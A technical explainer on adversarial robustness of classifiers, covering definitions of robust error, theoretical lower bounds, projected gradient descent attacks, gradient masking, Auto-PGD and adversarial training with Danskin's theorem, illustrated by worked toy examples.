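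They recommend the error-region definition in general, because it is the only one of the three that guarantees x′ is misclassified. It also gives a perfect classifier a robust error of 0. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the true rule in the toy example has a robust error of 2/4, no better than the model's, because the attacker can move both (−0.2, 0.9) and (−0.5, 0.5) across the line x₂ = 0.75. The true rule correctly changes its answer for both points, but this definition counts those changes as errors.

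Practitioners use corrupted instance anyway because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a test set supplies the label of x but nobody has labels for the altered inputs. Prediction change needs no labels, but a model that gives the same answer to everything gets a perfect score. The usual way to make corrupted instance trustworthy is to keep the budget small. Uesato and colleagues assume truth proximity, meaning that ε is small enough that the correct label doesn't change within the ball. This assumption is reasonable for small changes to photographs but harder to defend as budgets grow, so a claim about robustness at a large ε should come with some reason to think that the correct labels don't change.

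### The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

If two equally likely inputs have opposite labels and their perturbation balls overlap, the attacker can move either one to the same point z in the overlap. Any label the model gives z is wrong for one of the two inputs, so its robust error is at least 1/2. No training method or architecture can avoid this, because the two attacked inputs are identical.

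This happens in the toy example. The points (−0.2, 0.9) and (−0.5, 0.5) have opposite labels and are 0.4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so their squares meet once the budget reaches 0.2. Each point has probability 1/4, so at a budget of 0.3 every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/4. A classifier that always answers + reaches this minimum, while the toy model and the true rule both have higher robust error. Under the corrupted-instance definition, a constant classifier can therefore score better than the true rule when the balls are too big. If every input has one correct label, balls around points with opposite labels can overlap only where truth proximity fails, since a point in the overlap can't have both labels.

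Bhagoji and colleagues turned the two-point argument into an exact formula for two equally likely classes. Pair each example of one class with an example of the other. A pair costs 0 if the two balls overlap and 1 if they don't. The optimal transport cost C is the average cost of the cheapest pairing, and

lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2

For instance, with three examples per class and at most one overlapping pair in any pairing, C is 2/3 and the formula gives 1/6, or one mistake in six examples. The lower bound holds because each overlapping pair forces a mistake. The harder part of the theorem is proving that some classifier makes no other mistakes. The theorem allows that classifier to be any function, so for a restricted family, such as one network architecture, the formula gives only a lower bound.

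To apply it to images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, marked every pair less than 2ε apart as overlapping, and solved the matching problem. In the ℓ∞ norm, the bound was almost always 0. It became positive for CIFAR-10 only above a budget of 0.2, more than six times the conventional 8/255, and for MNIST at 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. In the ℓ2 norm, the bounds were more informative, and adversarially trained networks had errors clearly above the minimum.

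So overlapping balls don't explain why image classifiers fail at ordinary budgets, at least on these samples. But a minimum of 0 on 4,000 images doesn't prove that the minimum is 0 for the distribution they came from, because an unrestricted function can memorise a finite set.

A distribution with a known formula avoids this problem. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, which shows how the best classifier changes with the budget. Suppose that each input has one strong feature with mean 1 and a hundred weak features with mean 0.2, all with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and that the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2. The attacker can then erase the weak features completely. The worst-case margin gives the errors of two linear classifiers:

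| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights every feature by its mean | 1.3% | 36% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 16% | 21% |

Of all classifiers, linear or not, the first has the lowest clean error and the second has the lowest robust error. A developer has to give up one to get the other. This trade-off arises because the ℓ∞ attacker's ball has a different shape from the round Gaussian noise. If the shapes match, one classifier is best at every budget.

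### More than two classes and other losses

With several classes, three or more balls may share a point, and pairing is no longer enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, replace it with a linear program. For each example v, let p_v be its probability and q_v the chance that the model answers correctly on the worst alteration of v. If several examples from different classes have a common point in their balls, the model's probabilities for their labels at that point add up to at most 1, so their q_v must too. The program finds

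lowest robust error = 1 − max Σ p_v·q_v

subject to one such constraint for every overlapping group.

They compared this minimum with the error of adversarially trained networks on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), using 1,000 images of each and an ℓ2 attacker. At a budget where the minimum was near 0, the network's error was still about 0.6, not far below the 0.67 expected from guessing among three equally common classes. Larger architectures helped only a little. The gap was much larger than in earlier two-class experiments, and the paper leaves open whether the networks can't represent a better classifier or the training fails to find one.

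Certified models, which come with proofs of their robustness, were also far from the minimum. The best one found for CIFAR-10 had an error of 0.6 at an ℓ2 budget of 1, where the minimum is again 0. That figure counts inputs without a proof as errors, so the model's true robust error may be lower.

The full program quickly becomes too large to solve for ten classes. Keeping only the constraints for pairs of examples still gives a lower bound, and at small budgets this bound is very close to the full program's solution. CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3 has about 3 million overlapping triples and 10 million overlapping groups of four, none of which changed the bound.

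These results count mistakes, whereas training usually minimises cross-entropy. In October 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extended the bounds to several classes and a wide range of losses. For cross-entropy and a fixed budget, the constraints are the same as in the linear program, but the objective becomes

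lowest robust cross-entropy = min of −Σ p_v·log q_v

For two equally likely points with overlapping balls, choosing q = 1/2 for both gives the minimum cross-entropy, log 2, or about 0.69. The older bound of 1/2 is looser but still valid, because cross-entropy is never smaller than the chance of a mistake.

García Trillos and García Trillos computed the new bounds for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The minimum rises with the budget, and in the ℓ∞ norm it does so in steps, because the distances between images cluster around a few values. At large ℓ∞ budgets their solver didn't converge for cross-entropy. They could still use losses between the count of mistakes and cross-entropy, which give bounds of intermediate tightness. The experiments are small, so the contribution is mainly the theory.

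### Robust error of a randomised model

For a randomised model, the loss in the formula becomes the probability of a wrong answer, as in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021). The robust error is then the highest such probability over T(x), averaged over examples.

When noise of standard deviation 0.25 is added to each coordinate in the toy model, the worst alterations at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 are still the same corners of the square. The four probabilities of error there are about 0.02, 0.70, 0.24 and 1.00. The robust error is their average, 0.49, compared with 0.50 without noise. The noise makes some certain failures only probable and some certain successes less certain, and these effects nearly cancel here. The clean error rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

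Another way to randomise is to keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each prediction, choosing classifier Mᵢ with probability αᵢ. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) contrasts this with an ordinary ensemble, which adds up the classifiers' scores and always returns the label with the highest total. The random mixture's clean error is the weighted average of the individual clean errors. Its robust error is at most the weighted average of the individual robust errors, because the same x′ is used against every classifier. This is why the coin toss helped in Meunier and colleagues' example, though a mixture can still do worse than its best classifier.

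Whether randomness can beat every deterministic classifier depends on the number of classes. Dai, Ding and colleagues show that with two classes and a finite set of examples, the best deterministic classifier does as well as the best randomised one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one even with two classes, but they penalise the attacker for changing inputs, so the two results don't conflict.

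With three classes, the plain budget is enough for a randomised classifier to beat every deterministic one. Take three equally likely points, one from each class, whose balls overlap in pairs but have no point common to all three. (This is possible with discs in the plane, but not with squares whose sides are parallel.) A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the points, because it must choose a single label wherever two balls overlap, so its robust error is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability in each overlap. Each point is then classified correctly at least half the time, and the robust error is 1/2.

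On real images, randomised classifiers seem to have only a small advantage over deterministic ones. For the ten-class problems, the lower bound on robust error for randomised classifiers nearly matched an upper bound for the best deterministic one at commonly used perturbation budgets, so randomness could lower the minimum error only slightly.

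## How does projected gradient descent find an adversarial example?

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the highest loss the attacker can reach in T(x). For a neural network, the attacker has to search, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack procedure P̃ that approximates the ideal attack P.

Despite its name, PGD increases the loss. Optimisation textbooks usually present problems as minimisation, so Mądry and colleagues describe PGD as descent on the negative loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss.

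### The algorithm

Like training, PGD uses a surrogate loss L, usually cross-entropy. Given an input x with label y, a budget ε and a step size α, the attack goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around x.
2. Compute g, the gradient of L with respect to the input, at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the new point lies outside the ball, project it, meaning replace it with the nearest point inside. For images, also bring every pixel back into the valid range from 0 to 1.
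5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points. The attack succeeds if any run finds an input that the model gets wrong.

The direction in step 3 depends on the norm. With Π for the projection, the updates are:

- **ℓ∞:** new x = Π(x + α·sign(g))
- **ℓ2:** new x = Π(x + α·g/‖g‖₂)

An ℓ∞ step can change every number by up to α. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, the best step changes each number by the full α, so only the signs in g matter. An ℓ2 step has a fixed total length, and the best direction for it is the gradient itself. Both projections are easy to compute. The ℓ∞ projection clips each number to within ε of its original value. The ℓ2 projection multiplies the total change by ε/d if its length d exceeds ε.

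The toy classifier sign(2·x₁ − x₂) shows a complete run. Take the second point, (0.5, 0.4), with label +, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and α = 0.1, and start at the point itself instead of at random. The gradient of the logistic loss there is about (−0.71, 0.35), so its signs are (−1, +1), and each step lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1:

| Steps taken | Point | Score | Logistic loss | Model's answer |
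|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.44 | + |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.55 | + |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.0 | 0.69 | on the boundary |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.3 | 0.85 | − (wrong) |

The attack fails after one step but succeeds after three. A fourth step would lead to (0.1, 0.8), which is outside the square, so the projection would return the point to (0.2, 0.7). Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 with the same α, each step lowers the score by 0.1·√5. The scores after the three steps are 0.38, 0.15 and −0.07, so this attack also succeeds, but by a small margin.

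### The one-step attack and where it fails

If the attacker starts at x and takes a single ℓ∞ step with α = ε, PGD becomes the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

On the toy point with ε = 0.3, a single step of size ε reaches (0.2, 0.7), the same corner that three small steps reached. The score there is 0.6 − 0.3·3 = −0.3, which matches the worst-case margin from the formula for linear classifiers. One step is enough because the signs of a linear model's gradient are the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25, and no ℓ∞ attack on that model can do better at the same budget.

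The gradient of a neural network changes from place to place. A very small network is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the score is

4·|x − 0.35| − 0.1

Two ReLU units, the most common building blocks of neural networks, can compute an absolute value, which gives the score a V-shaped valley. At x = 0.5 the score is 0.5 and the answer + is correct. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can reach any x from 0.2 to 0.8, and the model is wrong between 0.325 and 0.375. The gradient correctly shows that the attacker should lower x, but one step of 0.3 ends at 0.2, on the far side of the valley, where the score is 0.5 again and the answer is still correct.

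Real networks have many such bends. Mądry and colleagues found that some of the perturbations PGD finds point against the gradient at the original image, and that the perturbations align less with that gradient as the budget grows. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. At small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that the one-step attack does about as well as PGD.

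### Steps, step size and restarts

More steps don't help if the step size is wrong. In the one-number network, steps of 0.1 lead from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.3, where the slope reverses and the next step goes back to 0.4. The score is 0.1 at both 0.3 and 0.4, so the search can alternate between them forever without finding a mistake. With steps of 0.05, it reaches 0.35 in three steps and finds one.

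The steps can also be too small, given how many PGD takes. In one attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, which could move a pixel at most 0.4 from its random starting value. The ball was 0.6 wide, so a pixel that started near one side could not reach the other.

Restarts help because a loss surface can have many separate hills. A run succeeds only if its starting point lies in what *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, the region from which uphill steps lead there. Results from Mądry and colleagues for an adversarially trained MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3, show what both kinds of effort buy:

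| Attack | Restarts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

The last row costs up to 2,000 gradient computations per image, against one for the first. Nothing about the network differs between the rows.

### The choice of loss, and gradient masking

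PGD can also fail because the gradient is useless, however well the attacker chooses the steps. Multiplying both weights of the toy classifier by 1,000 changes none of its answers, so the robust error stays the same. But the score at (0.5, 0.4) is now 600, and the gradient of the logistic loss contains a factor of about e^(−600). The 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use rounds this to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it started.

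*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that a published CIFAR-10 defence had cross-entropy gradients of exactly zero for almost every pixel value. An attack using these gradients left accuracy at 79.7%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.3%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

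Another remedy is a different loss. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. It is positive when the model is wrong, and its gradient doesn't fade as the model becomes more confident. Uesato and colleagues used it for that kind of reason: the raw scores respond to the input in a more linear way than the probabilities that cross-entropy uses. Croce and Hein go further and divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores cancels out. With this loss, accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 defence fell to 44.5%. (Cross-entropy can also mislead an attack when nothing underflows, as a later section explains.)

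This problem is called gradient masking. The model still has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't lead to them. The gradients may be zero, noisy or undefined, or may point the wrong way near the original image. A random start is partly a precaution against that last case.

Masking can be accidental. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers off, so the attacker can't compute a useful gradient through it. The defence had kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against attacks computed on the undefended network. Uesato and colleagues instead estimated the gradient from the loss alone. They nudged each pixel up or down at random, compared the loss with the loss after the opposite nudge, and averaged over many such pairs. An attack using this estimate reduced accuracy to 0%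 at a budget of 2/255.

A common check for masking is to run PGD for longer. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a variant of adversarial training that reuses old adversarial examples, reports that more steps and restarts barely lowered its model's accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign that the attack is near full strength and that the gradients are sound. Running PGD for longer can reveal that the original search was too short, but it can't detect flat gradients, because PGD would not move on the rescaled toy model however many steps it ran. *MemLoss* also reports results from other attacks, which are better evidence about masking.

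### Do many restarts show that PGD has found the worst input?

A neural network's loss surface could in principle have high peaks anywhere, so Mądry and colleagues used restarts to investigate whether PGD gets close to the true maximum.

Madry et al. ran PGD on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 20 random points in the ball around each image, and plotted the loss at each step. The loss rose similarly in every run and soon levelled off. They then took five images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball.

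"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" concludes that PGD is close to the best possible first-order attack, one that uses only the loss and its gradient. If 100,000 runs find no peak in the loss much higher than the typical one, a much higher peak must be very hard to reach by following gradients, and other first-order attacks would presumably miss it too. A model that withstands PGD should then withstand all of them. The paper compares this with cryptography, which promises security only against attackers with limited computing power. It acknowledges that isolated higher peaks may exist.

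The experiment shows that the runs agree with one another, which is weaker than showing that they agree with the true maximum. For small networks one can check, because an exact solver can examine every case and return either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* did this for the whole MNIST test set. These are its results for four networks with the same architecture, each trained for its own ℓ∞ budget:

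| Budget | Error found by PGD | Exact robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At the largest budget, PGD missed an adversarial example for almost one test image in ten. The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the ball, where the basin of attraction is probably small. The paper points out that someone could therefore make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just within the budget.

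These four networks were trained using mathematical bounds on the loss rather than PGD examples, so they differ somewhat from those Mądry and colleagues studied. But PGD also missed some adversarial examples on an adversarially trained network with a different architecture. At a budget of 0.1, it found an error of 9.03%, while the exact error was 9.74%. This gap is wider than the one in the table at the same budget.

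*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a case where PGD misses an adversarial example. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts never changes the network's classification of a handwritten 8, but an exact solver finds an allowed image that the network classifies as a 2. That image sits in a corner of the ball of allowed images, and PGD with steps that are too large bounces between the edges without settling there. Over much of the ball, the gradient also points toward a different, lower peak in the loss.

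Neither result contradicts the claim about first-order attacks, because an exact solver is not a first-order attack. But the results show that a model can withstand first-order attacks without having low robust error.

The claim has held up fairly well on adversarially trained networks. Uesato and colleagues ran their gradient-free search on one such CIFAR-10 network and found mistakes that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. Croce and Hein later attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with an improved PGD, still using cross-entropy, and lowered its accuracy from the published 47.04% to 44.75%. On the matching MNIST network, a random search without gradients lowered accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the improved PGD. Errors of two or three points matter little when judging whether adversarial training works at all, but they can change the ranking of models with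 similar scores.

PGD's runs may also share a bias, which would make their clustering less informative. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) finds that PGD-type searches tend to converge on the same local optimum, and that a search that chooses its directions differently explores more and succeeds more often. One long run of that search from a fixed start did almost as well as five shorter runs from random starts, so its variety came from the directions it took. But the end points that Mądry and colleagues found were far apart, so convergence on the same optimum can't fully explain the clustering.

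Smooth, similar loss curves are also a poor guide to robustness, as Durgule (2026) concludes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. Durgule recorded every step of 20-step PGD runs on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network was adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1 and another at 0.2. Their average loss curves looked similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8% and 68%.

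That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had robust accuracies of 73% and 75%, so similar curves would be expected. It is more useful to compare how much the gradient's direction changes from one step to the next. At the first step, the average similarity (1 means no change) was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was more robust, so steady gradients are not a sign of a robust model. The number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks best, but this is partly true by definition, since an input that the network classifies correctly at every step is one that PGD failed to break.

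### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size. They ran it for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on well-known robust networks. Each run levelled off below the loss a better search could reach, so a plateau doesn't mean PGD has found the maximum loss.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, chooses the step size as it goes. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, so that it can explore. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the large early steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if either of these holds:

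- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far and continues from there. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores first and refines later. The user chooses only the number of steps. The rule would also fix the search that bounces between 0.3 and 0.4 in the one-number network. None of the bounces raises the loss, so the rule would halve the step to 0.05, and the next step would land on 0.35.

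Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, and most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where very large steps worked better. But the average gain was modest. Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the strongest fixed-step version. Switching to the rescaled margin loss lowered Auto-PGD's figure to 48.5%, so on these networks the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

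### Searching for the smallest change

PGD asks whether the attacker can succeed within a given budget. A minimum-norm attack asks how small a successful change can be:

find the smallest ‖δ‖ such that M(x + δ) ≠ y

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's classification. For the toy point (0.5, 0.4), the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.2, so the perturbation must be slightly larger than 0.2.

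For a neural network, this is as hard as finding the ideal attack, and a search may again miss the best answer. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe a version of Auto-PGD that changes the size of the ball during the run. It first estimates the distance to the boundary from the score and the gradient. For the toy point, the estimate would be 0.6/3 = 0.2, which is exact because the model is linear. When the search finds an input the model misclassifies, it shrinks the ball toward the size of the smallest successful change so far. Otherwise, it enlarges the ball. The adjustments get smaller as the run goes on.

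An attack that looks for the smallest adversarial change needs only one search per input to cover every budget. Measured robust accuracy at any ε is the share of inputs for which the smallest change found is larger than ε, where inputs the model already misclassifies count as needing a change of 0. A fixed-budget attack has to repeat the whole search for each point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε. To draw comparable curves for a standard set of fixed-budget attacks, Scionis and colleagues had to run the set at ten budgets for every model and interpolate.

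A minimum-norm attack may miss a smaller change that would also succeed, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. The whole measured curve of accuracy against perturbation size can therefore be too high, just as the accuracy measured with PGD at a single size can.

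## What does adversarial training do, step by step?

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ with a low average loss on the training set. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: (1/m) · Σ [ max over x′ in T(xᵢ) of L(M_θ(x′), yᵢ) ]

Here M_θ is the model with parameters θ, the sum runs over the m training examples, and L is a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. The training set replaces the distribution D used in the formula for robust error, and the surrogate loss replaces the count of mistakes. Mądry and colleagues trace min–max objectives like this to Abraham Wald's statistical work of the 1930s and 1940s.

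If this objective were close to zero, no attack in T, including those not yet invented, could succeed on any training example. This is a stronger aim than resisting a list of known attacks, although it covers only the training examples.

### The training loop

In practice, A_train approximates this minimum by alternating between attacking the model and improving it:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
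2. Run PGD on each example against the current model, which gives an altered input x′ with the same label.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered batch with respect to θ, holding every x′ fixed.
4. Move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
5. Discard the altered inputs and go back to step 1.

Each update changes the model, so an altered input that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones. When the loop ends, A_train returns M_θ, which the defender deploys unchanged.

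### One update by hand

The toy classifier has weights w = (2, −1), and its second point is (0.5, 0.4) with label +. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD moves the point to (0.2, 0.7), where the score is −0.3. For a + example, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is −p·x, where p = 1/(1 + e^score) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. At the attacked input, p is 0.57, so an update with learning rate 1 adds 0.57·(0.2, 0.7), or about (0.11, 0.40), to the weights.

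Ordinary training would use the clean input instead. There p is 0.35, and the update adds 0.35·(0.5, 0.4), or about (0.18, 0.14).

| | Before | After a clean update | After an adversarial update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (2.18, −0.86) | (2.11, −0.60) |
| Score at (0.5, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 3.00 | 3.04 | 2.71 |
| Worst-case margin | −0.30 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

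The adversarial update does better partly because it is bigger. The model is wrong at the attacked input, so the gradient there is larger. The update's direction also matters. The worst-case margin is the clean margin minus 0.3 times the sum of absolute weights. Both updates raise the clean margin, but the clean update also raises the sum, while the adversarial update lowers it, so the attack can reduce the margin by less.

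The new worst-case margin is 0.004 before rounding, so the point is now barely robust. The model's robust error on the four points falls from 2/4 to 1/4, the lowest any classifier can reach at this budget. After the clean update it would still be 2/4. The adversarial update also reduces the worst-case margin of the third point, (−0.2, 0.9), from 0.40 to 0.15. In a real batch, the update averages the gradients of many examples, which often conflict in this way.

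### Choices and computing cost

"Adversarial training" names a family of algorithms, and two members can produce very different models. To get one particular A_train, the developer has to settle at least the following, shown here with what Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Attack space | ℓ∞ ball with budget 8/255 |
| Inner attack | 7 PGD steps of 2/255 on the cross-entropy loss |
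| Starting points | One random start per image, no restarts |
| Model family | A ResNet, a common type of image network, with layers ten times wider than usual |
| Data | CIFAR-10 training images with random crops and flips |
| Mix of inputs | Attacked images only |
| Outer optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, with a step size that falls during training |

They skipped restarts during training because training goes through the dataset many times, and each image gets a new random start on every pass. An evaluation attacks each image only once, so the extra starts are worth the added computation.

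Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The smallest digit classifiers learned to give the same answer to every image when trained against PGD, although ordinary training made them accurate. On CIFAR-10, the standard-width network reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% against 20-step PGD. The wide network reached 87.3% and 45.8%, so the extra width mostly improved clean accuracy.

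Developers usually use the same outer optimiser as in ordinary training, gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* questions this choice because it finds that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients, and momentum methods converge more slowly when gradients vary a lot.

The stopping point also has to be chosen carefully, because after a certain point, further training makes the model less robust on new data. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, list this effect, called robust overfitting, among the method's known problems. Two runs that differ only in when they stop can therefore have noticeably different robust errors.

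An ordinary training update needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds about the same amount of computation, so adversarial training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training for the same number of updates. That is about 8 times as much for the CIFAR-10 settings above, and 41 times for the 40-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on digits. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) point out in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* that the program has to construct adversarial examples for the entire training set repeatedly.

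### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 of the loop holds x′ fixed, even though the worst input depends on θ and so should move when the model changes. Mądry and colleagues justified this step with a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s.

Write φ(θ) for the highest loss over T(x), and suppose that exactly one input x* reaches it. Under smoothness conditions, the theorem gives

gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of L(M_θ(x*), y) with respect to θ, holding x* fixed

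The worst input moves when θ changes, but for a very small change in θ, that movement has a negligible effect on the loss. The theorem applies to the update on the toy classifier because only one corner of the square has the highest loss. The gradient at that corner is therefore the true gradient of the worst-case loss.

If several inputs tie for the highest loss, φ may have no gradient. The theorem then gives only the rate at which φ changes when θ moves in a direction h:

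rate of change of φ along h = max over the tied inputs x* of [ h · gradient at x* ]

When several inputs tie for the highest loss, a direction lowers the worst-case loss φ only if it lowers the loss at all of them. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that stepping against the gradient at just one of these inputs does not always lower φ, contrary to what Mądry and colleagues concluded.

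The proof shows that φ rises when θ moves along the gradient at a worst input, and wrongly concludes that φ must fall when θ moves the opposite way. That holds for a smooth function but not for a maximum with ties. Cevher, Latorre's coauthor on *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, uses |θ| as the counterexample in his slides. It is the maximum of θ·δ over all δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every δ ties, and |θ| rises in both directions.

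That example is a little unfair to adversarial training, since |θ| is already at its minimum at 0 and no step could improve it. But the same thing can happen where improvement is possible. Suppose that a model has two parameters and that two inputs tie for the highest loss, with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). For a small step, the losses change in proportion to these figures:

| Direction of the step | First loss | Second loss | Worst-case loss |
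|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), against the first gradient | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1), against the second gradient | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| (0, −0.5), against their average | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (−0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Training on either input alone raises the worst-case loss, and a smaller learning rate doesn't help because it shrinks all the changes together. The last direction works because it goes against a weighted average of the gradients, 0.6 of the first and 0.4 of the second. This is the shortest such average, and going against it lowers the worst-case loss fastest for a given step length. Latorre and colleagues propose a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that finds several high-loss inputs for each example and looks for the weights that give the shortest average.

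### Does the mistake matter in practice?

Exact ties for the worst input are presumably rare in neural networks. Cevher argues that the worst input is typically not unique, because attacks from different starting points find inputs that are far apart but have similar losses. But similar losses aren't equal, and if one input is strictly worst, a small enough step against the gradient at that input lowers φ.

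A step may have to be very small to lower the worst-case loss. Suppose the first loss in the example is 1.00 and the second is 0.99, with the same gradients as before. As the step against the first gradient gets longer, the worst-case loss falls until the step length reaches 0.005, then rises, and beyond 0.01 it is higher than it was at the start. At realistic learning rates, a near tie between the losses can therefore have the same effect as an exact tie.

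But training takes many steps, and their errors can cancel. If training starts from the exact tie and always steps against the gradient of whichever loss is currently higher, the two losses go from (0, 0) to (−1, +1), then (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (−1, −1), in units of the step size. Every step raises one of the losses, but after five steps both are lower than at the start. Three of the steps used the first gradient and two used the second, which matches the weights 0.6 and 0.4. This calculation treats the losses as linear, so the result isn't guaranteed for a neural network, but it suggests how adversarial training can work even though the original justification is wrong.

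The corrected method had mixed results in experiments. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that it gained robustness faster than ordinary PGD training early on, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales values using batch averages). Ordinary PGD training still did better for the much more common networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and the researchers say current theory can't explain why.

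Results on text classifiers are another reason for caution. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Under an attack that replaces words with synonyms, accuracy was 20% after ordinary training, 27% after PGD training and 61% after training with Danskin's Descent Direction. But the last model gave nearly 100% probability to almost every answer, which disrupts the attack's search. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the ordinary model's scores to make it equally overconfident, its accuracy under the attack rose to 59% without extra training. The apparent gain largely disappeared once the attacker corrected for the overconfidence. They traced the problem to a step in the method that normalises the gradient, so the result is evidence against the implementation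 and has little bearing on Latorre and colleagues' mathematics.

### What if PGD misses the worst input?

Danskin's theorem applies to the true worst inputs, which PGD may not find. Mądry and colleagues reply that if PGD stops at a local peak, the theorem can be applied to a smaller attack space in which that peak is the highest point. If the peak is unique, this shows that the update lowers the loss against an attacker limited to that space. It doesn't show that the update lowers the loss at a higher peak elsewhere in T(x).

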